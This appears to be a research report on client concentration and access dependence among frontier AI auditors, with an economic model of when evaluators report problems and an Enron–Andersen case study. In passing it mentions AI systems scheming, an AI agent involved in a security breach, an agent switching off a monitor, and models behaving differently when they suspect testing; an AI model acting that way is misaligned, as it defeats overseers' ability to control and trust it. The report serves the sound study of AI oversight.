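# Client concentration and bilateral dependence in frontier AI audit markets

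## Who buys, who sells and who controls access in frontier AI auditing

Frontier AI auditing is the outside examination of the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A small group of nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes conducts the audits. Their findings should give people outside a developer sound reasons to believe or doubt what it says about safety and security. As in financial auditing, the developer usually picks the auditor and often pays for the audit. The developer also decides what the auditor may see. Economists and accounting scholars have studied client-paid auditing for decades, but mostly in markets where a large audit firm has hundreds of clients, while frontier AI auditing has only a handful.

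### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing a company

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them more precisely. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by testing it before release (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model. A full audit does both, with deep access to non-public information, and examines the whole organisation, including how it protects its models from theft, decides on releases and uses models it has not put on sale.

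Most current work is evaluation of models. Verification is rare, partly because developers seldom make claims specific enough to check, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They judged at the end of 2025 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR went further in early 2026. For its Frontier Risk Report it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the four companies used them. It asked what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) could do inside those companies without anyone's permission. That is a question about a company's operations, where earlier assessments had mostly looked at one model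 on the eve of its release. Even so, the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Here, "auditor" means any outside body that checks a company's claims, systems or practices for the benefit of others. An "evaluator" is an auditor of AI whose main work is testing models. Most such bodies call themselves evaluators.

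Many others benefit from an audit. A hospital or bank that wants to build on a model needs to know whether doing so is safe. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, adds insurers, who could make an audit a condition of cover, and investors, who want to avoid unknown risks. Governments and the public also rely on the results. These groups rarely commission or pay for audits. One published assessment can serve all of them, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to buy it.

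### The buyers

Frontier AI auditing has few possible clients by definition. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and few companies can afford to stay that close. Even fewer invite outside evaluation. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also used them but usually did not name them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part in outside evaluation less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release.

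Participation has been largely voluntary, though laws in Europe and some American states have begun to change that. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes auditing, told Kahn that the companies more or less write their own rules and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the federal process in the United States was also voluntary in September 2026.

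Frontier AI evaluators have few clients, by their own accounts. METR names five developers with which it has run pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research doesn't list its clients in *About Apollo*, but writes that it ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025. Work can also be concentrated among a few of an evaluator's clients. Between March and early November 2026, METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, recorded eight assessments, each covering one named developer's models, monitoring systems or risk reports. Six concerned Anthropic and two concerned OpenAI. These counts suggest that two developers account for much of METR's published company work, although they are a poor measure of hours worked and leave out the four-company Frontier Risk Report.

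### The sellers

Evaluators tend to specialise, so a developer worried about one risk chooses from a much shorter list than the whole field. METR studies AI agents and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research works on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio assesses biological risks. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, emphasises methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards hold up under attack. The field also includes larger commercial firms such as Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients, according to Curi. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's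 models before release.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the entire specialised workforce was only a few hundred full-time employees. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, or 36 to 70 in total. The estimate is approximate, but several of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce and know the field from inside. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart had substantially fewer resources.

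Funding has grown quickly since then. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised in six months. FAR.AI announced its own funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Apollo began in June 2023 with a philanthropic grant of about $1.5 million (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Brundage's institute, AVERI, does no audits itself, but its budget suggests roughly what labour costs in this field. Kahn reports a target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate METR's new commitments would pay for some 150 years of one person's work. The true figure is probably lower, since METR competes with the developers for staff.

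Headcount appears to have changed more slowly, based on public information. METR's website listed at least 25 technical staff in November 2026, plus operations and policy staff, which fits the January range. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office, aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year, and planned to open an office in Washington. These figures suggest the field still numbers in the hundreds.

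Auditors struggle to hire because their clients compete for the same people. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it must recruit researchers who might otherwise work at the frontier labs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role that it lacks. People commonly move between auditors and labs in a community this small. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who left for METR, and reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

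### Money, and access as a second currency

Three patterns of funding are in use, and several organisations mix them.

Apollo Research states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, because it expected demand to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. It now has outside investors and a product for monitoring AI agents, and philanthropy still supports its policy work and part of its research.

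METR relies on philanthropy, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Public money pays for the government institutes, and a little of it reaches private evaluators. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office and receives funding from the UK institute.

METR does not depend on developers for money, but it accepts access from them and what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text by which developers meter and price use of their models, so free tokens amount to free use.

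Access matters as much as money because only the developer can supply the deeper kinds. Anyone can pay to send questions to a released model and study the answers, which is called black-box access. Deeper access covers the model's written reasoning, its internal computations, its training records, or versions without the usual safeguards. Access also includes talking to the developer's staff. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people.

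Access also helps an evaluator attract donors, recruits and government attention, because it allows findings with fewer caveats. In its *Progress Report* to donors, METR said the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion about the four companies without the caveats of earlier projects. A public institute similarly relies on a developer's agreement to see an unreleased model, even though the state pays its salaries.

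Private contracts usually set the terms of access. Developers can be generous, but the decision remains theirs. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported. METR also took part in the outside investigation after an OpenAI agent was involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent.

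### Measuring dependence

Accounting research treats *auditor independence* as a matter of degree. It is the probability that an auditor will report a problem it has found. An auditor that would report nine of every ten serious problems it finds has an independence of 0.9. Five other terms describe what an auditor or its client has at stake.

A *quasi-rent* is the extra money an auditor earns by keeping a client instead of dropping it. If a client pays $500,000 a year and the same staff could bring in $400,000 elsewhere, the quasi-rent is $100,000 a year.

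*Access value* is what continued access to a developer's models, staff and records is worth to an evaluator, apart from any fee. If seeing one developer's unreleased models lets an evaluator raise an extra $300,000 a year from donors, the access value is at least $300,000 a year.

An *outside option* is what a party can still get if the relationship ends. An evaluator that loses its access can still test the public versions of the models.

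*Client importance* is one client's share of everything an auditor stands to lose. Suppose an evaluator earns a quasi-rent of $100,000 from each of four clients, and that access is worth $700,000 at the first and $100,000 at each of the others. The first client then accounts for $800,000 of the $1.4 million at stake, or 57%, although it pays only a quarter of the fees.

*Bilateral dependence* is a relationship in which each side would lose a lot if the other left, though not necessarily equally. For example, a developer and a biological-risk tester depend on each other if the developer would have to postpone a launch without the tester and the tester would lose half its work without the developer.

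The number of clients changes these quantities a great deal. Two hypothetical audit firms each have 40 staff, $10 million in yearly fees and $9.5 million in yearly costs. One has 40 clients that pay equal fees, and the other has four.

| | Forty clients | Four clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from each client | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Each client's share of fees | 2.5% | 25% |
| Fees left if one client leaves | $9.75 million | $7.5 million |
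| Yearly result before any cuts | $250,000 surplus | $2 million deficit |

The first firm can lose a client and still make a surplus, but the second must find a replacement or cut costs equal to the pay and overheads of eight or nine people. If its clients are frontier developers, the second firm may have only one or two others to approach, and it has also lost access to a quarter of the companies it exists to examine.

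Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks from other professions of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, above which income from one client could reasonably seem to threaten independence. With equal clients, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. If METR's five past partners paid equal fees, each would account for 20%. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors of frontier AI may struggle to meet either benchmark and that a higher one may be necessary. They also note that a firm could reduce its dependence by taking other work. Chiodo's 30 companies show that there are clients in the wider AI industry, but working for them does not replace access to a frontier model.

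Four conditions of this market bear on whether auditors report bad news:

- *Client concentration*: a few buyers account for most of the demand, so each one weighs heavily with any specialist auditor.
- *Access withholding*: a developer can refuse, delay or narrow an evaluator's access, or threaten to.
- *Thin supply*: there are too few competent auditors to replace one easily or to cover all the demand.
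- *Freedom from liability*: an auditor that misses a problem, or stays silent about one, owes nothing to the people who relied on its report.

Evaluators who are free from liability in this sense could still face other lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest finding that hurt the developer's sales or share price.

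## A simple model of an auditor with few clients

An auditor that hides a problem for one client risks losing its other clients if the truth comes out. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, treated the income from those other clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. This bond is large for a firm with hundreds of clients, small for a firm with four, and zero for a firm with only one.

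### How other clients become a bond

Simunic and Stein explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986) that auditing a company costs more in the first year than in later years, because the auditor's staff must learn how the business works. Rival auditors expect to earn back the extra cost later, so they bid a first-year fee below the first-year cost, which accountants call "low-balling".

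Suppose the first year with a client costs an auditor $200,000 and each of the next four costs $100,000. Ignoring interest, a fee of $120,000 a year just covers the five-year total of $600,000. The auditor loses $80,000 in the first year and makes $20,000 in each of the other four. If the client leaves after the first year, the auditor never recovers its $80,000. That sum is the auditor's quasi-rent, which the client can threaten to take away by leaving.

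The client would lose something too, because a new auditor would also have to learn the business and, with four years left, would need $125,000 a year to break even. DeAngelo therefore saw the pair as what *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) calls a bilateral monopoly. The paper uses that framework to study large clients.

Quasi-rents give an auditor a reason to please each client, but also a reason to keep the trust of the others. With ten such clients, an auditor that hides a problem for one risks up to $720,000 to protect $80,000, while with two clients it risks $80,000 to protect the same amount. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, concludes that what an auditor has invested in its clients weakens its independence if it has one client and protects it if it has many different ones. He also corrects DeAngelo, who linked independence to the size of the audit firm. Bigger audit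 firms also tend to have bigger clients, so how widely a firm's income is spread across clients may matter more than the firm's size.

Simunic and Stein doubted parts of DeAngelo's argument. When they wrote, nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. They also found DeAngelo vague on why a bigger bond should help an auditor discover problems. She defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. By this definition, an auditor that finds 80% of serious problems and reports half of those has a quality of 0.4. The bond most clearly affects the share of discovered problems that the auditor reports. Arruñada suggests that an auditor may not look hard for problems it would rather not report, which would connect the bond to discovery as well.

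The doubt about the learning curve matters less in frontier AI. An evaluator whose fees only cover its costs still has access to lose.

### Adding access, exposure and liability

The model below extends DeAngelo's argument to such an evaluator. It is an illustration created for this report, and its numbers are assumptions because nobody has measured them for a real evaluator.

An evaluator has found a serious problem at one developer and must either report it or hide it. Five quantities affect the choice:

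- *v* is what the client is worth to the evaluator over the rest of the relationship: the fee quasi-rent plus the access value.
- *d* is the probability that the evaluator loses the client if it reports the problem.
- *p* is the probability that outsiders find out if the evaluator hides the problem.
- *r* is the share of its other clients' combined value that the evaluator loses if outsiders find out.
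- *L* is everything else that it loses if outsiders find out, such as damages, a licence or grants.

Reporting has an expected cost of *d* × *v*. Hiding has an expected cost of *p* times the sum of *L* and the lost business from other clients. An evaluator that cares only about these stakes will report when

*d* × *v* ≤ *p* × (*L* + *r* × the combined *v* of the other clients).

Counting access as part of *v* has precedents in research on other professions. Lim's *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (2001) models financial analysts who forecast company earnings. In the model, analysts who please managers get better access to them, which improves their forecasts. The forecasts with the smallest expected error are therefore somewhat too optimistic, and data on analysts fitted the model's predictions. These analysts lean towards the company without being bribed, because they want to be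 accurate. An AI evaluator could similarly soften one finding to keep the access that will help it find the next problem.

Eraslan and Ozerturk's *Information Gatekeeping and Media Bias* models politicians who admit friendly news outlets and shut out critical ones. In the model, outlets can end up trading favourable coverage for access, so here too the dependence arises without a fee.

### Four equal clients

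Suppose each client is worth 1 (say, $1 million). An evaluator that reports a problem loses the client half the time (*d* = 0.5). If it hides the problem, outsiders discover it one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), and the evaluator then loses half the value of its other clients (*r* = 0.5). It has nothing else at stake (*L* = 0).

Reporting then costs 0.5 on average. Each additional client adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to the cost of hiding, so the evaluator needs ten other clients, or eleven in all, before hiding costs as much as reporting. With four clients in all, hiding costs 0.15.

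| | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven clients | 0.50 | 0.50 | Just |
| Four clients | 0.50 | 0.15 | No |
| Four clients, outside stake of 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Just |
| Four clients, exposure one time in three | 0.50 | 0.50 | Just |
| Four clients, *d* cut to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Just |
| Four clients, *d* cut to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | No |
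| Four clients, *p* raised to 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| Four clients, *d* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Yes |

A single change has to be drastic to make reporting worthwhile for the evaluator. The evaluator would need to stand to lose 3.5 times the value of a client, or outsiders would have to discover a third of all hidden problems, or the risk of losing the client would have to fall from 50% to 15%. Two moderate changes, halving the risk of losing the client and doubling the risk of exposure, are enough together, though neither is enough alone.

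Reputation alone cannot close the gap. Even if exposure cost the evaluator all of its other clients (*r* = 1), hiding would cost it 0.3, while reporting would cost 0.5. The evaluator would need six clients for reporting to cost less than hiding.

The same arithmetic can be used to assess the professional benchmarks of 10% or 15% of fees. Eleven equal clients each account for about 9% of what the evaluator has at stake, so the starting numbers happen to support a limit close to 10%. The limit depends on the risk of exposure. With *d* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.2, a client could account for up to 29%, but if outsiders rarely discover hidden problems, even 10% is too high. A limit on fees also ignores the evaluator's dependence on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues note that AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial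 dependence. The model implies that an evaluator should also disclose how much of its work relies on one developer's access.

### One client that outweighs the others

If one of the four clients instead accounts for half the total value of 4, it is worth 2 and the other three are worth two-thirds each. Reporting a problem at the large client costs 0.5 × 2 = 1, and hiding it costs 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. Reporting is now ten times as costly as hiding, up from about three times when the clients were equal in value.

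The remedies therefore have to be stronger. The evaluator would need an outside stake of 9 instead of 3.5, or the risk of losing the large client would have to fall to 5%. Better detection would be enough only if outsiders discovered every hidden problem.

The pair of moderate changes that worked for four equal clients also fails here. With *d* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.2, reporting a problem at the large client costs 0.5 and hiding it costs 0.2. At each small client, reporting costs 0.17 and hiding costs 0.33. The evaluator would therefore report problems at the three small developers and hide them at the large one, and its overall record would make it look mostly honest.

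Reynolds and Francis give a reason why large clients might get stricter treatment instead. A bad audit of a prominent company attracts more attention and bigger lawsuits. They estimated in 2000 that a claim for a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five largest accounting firms. In the model, both *p* and *L* would then rise with the size of the client.

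Greater attention to the large client is not enough by itself to make the auditor report. If the risk of exposure there doubles to 0.2, hiding costs 0.2 and reporting still costs 1. If the auditor also has an outside stake of 4 to lose, hiding costs 0.2 × (4 + 1) = 1, the same as reporting. Accounting firms have such a stake because investors can sue them. Studies that find accountants strict with their largest clients may therefore be a poor guide to how evaluators behave when nobody can sue them.

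The people who do an audit can also have a larger stake in the client than their firm does. In Reynolds and Francis's data for 1996, each big accounting firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of all the firm's clients. At the local offices that did the audits and signed the reports, the average client accounted for about 8% of the office's total. An AI evaluator with five developers as clients might likewise give each developer its own team. A team leader who works on one developer's models all year has much more to lose than the organisation does if the relationship ends.

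More clients do not always help, even in theory. *Effects of Multiple Clients on the Reliability of Audit Reports* (Beyer and Sridhar, 2006) showed that when an audit firm has limited wealth, an additional client can lower the quality of its audits. A related problem arises in the simpler model because an auditor can lose its bond only once. If it is already hiding ten problems, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, it has a 65% chance of losing the bond. Hiding an eleventh raises that chance by only 3.5 percentage points, so the bond deters an eleventh lapse much less than a first.

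### Taking the fees away

Many proposals for independent AI evaluation would first end payments from developers. Suppose that half of each client's value comes from fees and half from access. If the evaluator stops taking fees from all four equal clients, each is worth 0.5 instead of 1. The evaluator now loses 0.25 by reporting, instead of 0.5, and 0.075 by hiding, instead of 0.15. Both losses have halved, so the evaluator's choice doesn't change.

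This is because fees from the other clients were part of the bond, so ending them reduces what the evaluator can lose by hiding a problem as much as what it can lose by reporting one. If only the client with the problem stopped paying, reporting would cost 0.25 and hiding would still cost 0.15. The gap would be smaller, but reporting would still cost more than hiding.

Ending fees makes any outside stake more effective. The evaluator needs an outside stake of 3.5 when developers pay it, but only 1.75 when they don't. The stake could be legal liability, or grants that donors would withdraw if they learned the evaluator had hidden a problem.

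METR, which relies on philanthropy instead of developers' fees, is close to this second case. If donors would withdraw much of their support after a scandal, METR has a large *L* even if no court would hold it liable. But some donors may give because METR has access to models that others don't. Their money depends on continued access, so it belongs in *v* and adds to the cost of reporting. To strengthen an evaluator's independence, a donor could promise to keep funding it if a developer cuts off its access.

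### When clients want a lenient auditor

The bond works only if other clients punish an auditor for hiding problems. Arruñada explains that they might do so because banks and investors assume an auditor treats all its clients alike, so a scandal at one casts doubt on the accounts of the rest. A healthy company that hired the auditor to prove its health then loses some of what it paid for. It can move to another firm or stay and demand a lower fee, and *r* includes the auditor's losses from both responses.

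There is some evidence for this. Anne Beyer, quoted by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007), says that after the energy company Enron collapsed, the share prices of other companies with the same auditor also fell. *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* (University of Michigan News) describes research on companies that follow a leader in their industry. If the leader moves to a new auditor, pays more and then produces better financial reports, the researchers infer that it left over quality. Companies that follow the leader closely tend to leave the old auditor too.

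Arruñada writes that a company in trouble would instead like an auditor that is lenient but looks strict, because a favourable report helps only if outsiders believe it. Such a client objects to leniency only when it becomes a scandal, and it may value an auditor that has kept quiet for another client.

A small group of clients can learn privately which auditors are lenient. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, models credit rating agencies that have a public reputation among investors and a private one among the companies that pay for ratings. In markets with few such companies, agencies may inflate ratings to build both reputations at once. Bouvard and Levy (2018), in *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, reach a related result for a certifier with no competitors. A reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away weak ones. Beyond some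 point it can therefore reduce the certifier's profit, so concern for reputation may make the certifier less accurate.

Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, studied a case where leniency seems to have won business. The rating agency Standard & Poor's lost access to a large part of the market for commercial mortgage securities after a procedural mistake. It then eased its standards relative to other agencies, and the number of deals it rated partly recovered. The timing fits the idea that issuers reward leniency, although an agency might also regain some business as memories of its mistake fade.

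If developers don't punish a lenient evaluator, *r* is zero. The cost of hiding is then *p* × *L*, and the number of clients doesn't affect it. An evaluator with forty clients and no outside stake has no more reason to report than one with a single client.

Other developers might also avoid an evaluator that has just published a damaging report. In the starting example, with four clients, the expected cost of hiding a damaging finding is 0.15. If reporting on one developer costs the evaluator only 5% of the value of the other three, it loses another 0.15, which offsets the expected cost of hiding. Above 5%, each additional client raises the net cost of reporting honestly.

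Arruñada is more hopeful. In an extreme case where nobody can sue or punish auditors, he expects private reputation to make up for much of the lack of legal sanctions, because some clients will still want a truly independent audit. That may be right for a market with thousands of companies, but in the example with four clients, even the harshest response from all the other clients is not enough. And developers will want strict evaluators only if someone rewards them for it, for example a bank that refuses to use an AI system whose evaluator has lost credibility.

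### Who can afford to walk away

So far *d* has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on what the developer would gain and lose by cutting the evaluator off.

Economists call this problem "hold-up". One party makes an investment that has little value outside the relationship before the two can agree on everything that might come up. Once the first party has spent the money, the other can demand better terms. Oliver Williamson, an economist known for his work on contracts, stressed that people may exploit such an opening.

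Suppose an evaluator spends $600,000 on tests for one developer's internal systems, and could use only $100,000 worth of that work elsewhere. If the developer later narrows the access, the evaluator may accept bad terms to avoid losing the other $500,000. A contract cannot fully prevent this, because nobody can list in advance every record that an investigation will require. An evaluator that foresees the problem may instead build general tests that work on any public model. These tests make the evaluator less vulnerable to pressure, but may miss problems specific to the developer's own systems.

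The developer also invests in the relationship by checking the evaluator's staff, giving them secure equipment and explaining its systems. Its threat to end the relationship is more credible if it could replace the evaluator quickly or does not need one at all.

A shortage of competent evaluators can protect the one a developer already has. Suppose a developer can't launch without an audit, loses $10 million for each week a launch is late, and would gain $20 million by removing a critical evaluator. If a replacement needs six weeks to learn the system, removing the evaluator costs $60 million, so the developer's threat to do it is not credible. If many competent evaluators were available and one could start within a week, removal would cost $10 million and the developer could afford to carry out its threat.

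If the developer can instead launch without an audit, it doesn't have to wait for anyone, so it loses only whatever a good report would have been worth when it removes the evaluator. The shortage of evaluators then no longer gives this evaluator any leverage. Most frontier AI auditing has been in this position because participation has been largely voluntary.

A shortage of competent evaluators has two further effects, even where audits are compulsory. An evaluator with developers waiting for its services can replace lost fees quickly, so its fee quasi-rent is small. It cannot replace lost access this way, because no other developer can supply the first one's models. Developers also have no alternative to an evaluator that loses its reputation. Scarcity therefore lowers *r* as well as *d*.

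If scarcity cuts both from 0.5 to 0.25, reporting costs the evaluator with four equal clients 0.25, still more than three times the 0.075 that hiding costs. But the outside stake needed to make hiding as costly as reporting falls from 3.5 to 1.75. Scarcity therefore helps most when the evaluator has something to lose besides other clients.

The credibility of a threat also depends on when the developer makes it. Ending the evaluator's access after a damaging report comes out does not undo the damage. It helps the developer only if it prevents later reports or warns other evaluators, and a developer that deals with the same few evaluators at every launch may find that worthwhile. The developer has more to gain before publication. If it delays records or restricts an interview, the evaluator may never be sure enough of its finding to publish. These steps do the developer little harm and have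 innocent explanations, so a threat to take them is more credible than a threat to end access entirely.

Auditors that can work without a company's permission are in a stronger position. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013) models credit rating agencies that publish ratings nobody ordered. An agency that can do this can credibly threaten companies that refuse to pay with an unfavourable rating, so it can extract higher fees. Unfavourable ratings also strengthen the agency's reputation by showing investors that it resists the temptation to flatter companies.

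AI evaluators have only a weak version of this option. They can test a released model and publish the results, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. Developers also have some control over this testing, because researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Some researchers have called for a safe harbour, meaning a promise or rule that protects good-faith evaluators from both.

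Publicity can hurt a developer that carries out a threat to shut out an evaluator, even when other evaluators are easy to find. In Eraslan and Ozerturk's model, favourable coverage helps a politician only if the public finds it credible. The same would hold for favourable reports about a developer that admits only friendly evaluators. Customers may trust those reports while they don't know that the developer has refused access to others, but they have reason to trust them less once they find out.

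In the example above, the developer stood to gain $20 million by removing its critic. If customers who bring in $30 million of profit would hesitate after a public refusal, the developer is better off letting the critic stay. Disclosure has this effect only if customers care and can interpret the notice. Because developers have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and model security, a useful notice would state what the evaluator asked for, what the developer refused and what reason it gave. If every developer refuses the same kind of request, a notice about one reveals little about that company.

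### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an evaluator weighs only money, access and punishment. But many people enter this field because they worry about AI, and would report a serious problem even if doing so hurt them. The model can include this motive as a value the evaluator places on honesty. With four equal clients, hiding a problem is worth 0.35 more than reporting it, so an evaluator that would give up about a third of a client's value to stay honest will report. For the client that is worth 2, the gap is 0.9, so the evaluator would have to value honesty much more.

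Professional norms can make such motives more dependable. Arruñada notes that accounting firms pay partners for quality as well as revenue, limit how many years a partner serves one client, and send staff from one region to inspect another's work. Professional bodies also set codes of conduct. AI evaluators can adopt some of these methods now, although an organisation with 20 staff may struggle to rotate the only people who understand a developer's systems.

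The model also assumes that the evaluator knows it has found a serious problem. Arruñada, following work by Grout, Jewitt and Whittington, distinguishes hard information, which a court could check, from soft information, which the auditor can observe but not prove. A log that shows an AI agent switching off a monitor is hard information, while a researcher's judgement that an AI model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested is soft. Outsiders can seldom prove that an evaluator suppressed a judgement. If the risk of exposure is only 2%, the evaluator with four equal clients needs an outside stake of 23.5 before it gains more by reporting the problem than by staying silent.

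Doubt also reduces the evaluator's expected loss from staying silent. If the evaluator is 70% sure that a problem is real, that loss falls from 0.15 to 0.105, because exposure can hurt it only if the problem exists. A false alarm could damage its reputation or lead the developer to sue.

Simply raising liability is therefore risky. Arruñada warns that auditors who fear heavy penalties report only what they can defend in court and leave out their professional judgement. They may also add warnings they don't believe a client deserves. In AI, where much of the important evidence is still open to interpretation, a very large *L* could lead auditors to write long, cautious reports from which readers learn little.

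### Predictions

Cases from accounting, credit rating, pollution control and frontier AI can test the following predictions. Few of these cases will provide values for *d*, *p* or *r*, but most can show whether auditors became stricter or more lenient when one of the three changed.

- An auditor with little outside stake will be most lenient with the client that accounts for the largest share of what it can lose. If courts can punish it heavily for failures at prominent companies, this leniency should shrink or turn into extra strictness.
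- Ending fees across the board will change little if developers still control access and the evaluator has no outside stake. Unpaid evaluators that depend on access should then be about as cautious as paid ones. If unpaid evaluators consistently publish harsher findings under similar access terms, the model gives access too much weight.
- When clients want leniency, spreading an auditor's income across more of them will not make it stricter. Auditors may even win business by lowering their standards.
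- A shortage of auditors will strengthen them when a client needs an audit before it can sell or launch a product. It will give them little leverage when the client may go ahead without one.
- Developers will more often delay or narrow access than end it openly, especially before an evaluator publishes. They will do less of either when evaluators can disclose what they asked for and did not get.
- Arrangements that both protect auditors from retaliation and make hidden problems easier to discover will work better than arrangements that do only one. For example, assigning auditors to clients should achieve more if someone also rechecks a sample of their work.
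- Auditors will report hard evidence more reliably than judgements, because outsiders can more easily discover that an auditor suppressed it. Pressure from a client should therefore show first in the wording and interpretation of findings.

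## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the studies of important clients

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in 2001, had thousands of clients and could lose all of them by hiding problems at one. By DeAngelo's argument, it should have been among the world's most independent auditors. Yet it kept approving the accounts of Enron, a Houston energy trader, while some of its accountants doubted them. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

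### What Andersen knew

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, according to a U.S. Senate (2002) report on Enron's board. About $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also advised on some of the deals it had to audit. A special committee of Enron's board (Powers, 2002) counted $5.7 million in fees for advice on partnerships linked to Enron.

Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran the most important of these partnerships, which did business almost entirely with Enron. They bought poorly performing assets from Enron, which moved debt off its books. They also invested in vehicles called Raptors, which were meant to cover Enron's losses on some of its investments. Enron's own stock backed the Raptors, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The Powers committee found that such deals inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year,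 as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

In early February 2001, Andersen executives met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. Michael Jones, an Andersen accountant, summarised the meeting in an email that a House committee later released. According to Fox News (2015), the executives discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron. That month, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had checked the company's disclosures and would sign off.

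Carl Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on accounting questions. He began objecting to Enron's methods in 1999, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He later questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl." In March 2001, Andersen took Bass off Enron matters at Enron's request.

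Enron's directors told the Senate investigators that Andersen never passed its concerns on to them, although it regularly had the chance to speak to them without management present. But none of the audit committee members the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. When a senator asked the committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, at a hearing whether he had ever known an auditor to admit that it was too close to management, he replied, "They would not last very long if they did that."

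These records are valuable because outsiders can rarely tell whether an auditor missed a problem or kept quiet about it. Andersen had identified serious concerns and did not report them to the board. In the model's terms, this was at least partly a failure of independence rather than skill.

The records do not prove that fees were the reason. Andersen said the February meeting was a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Any such review might cover fees. Andrews (2002), in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, replied for the firm that the Powers committee was shielding Enron's leaders by blaming others, and that bad business decisions had ruined the company. In 2001 Andersen also concluded that the method it had recommended for the Raptors broke accounting rules, and it forced a correction that cut Enron's equity by $1.2 billion.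 Part of the failure may therefore have been honest error, which was harder to admit because Andersen was checking its own advice.

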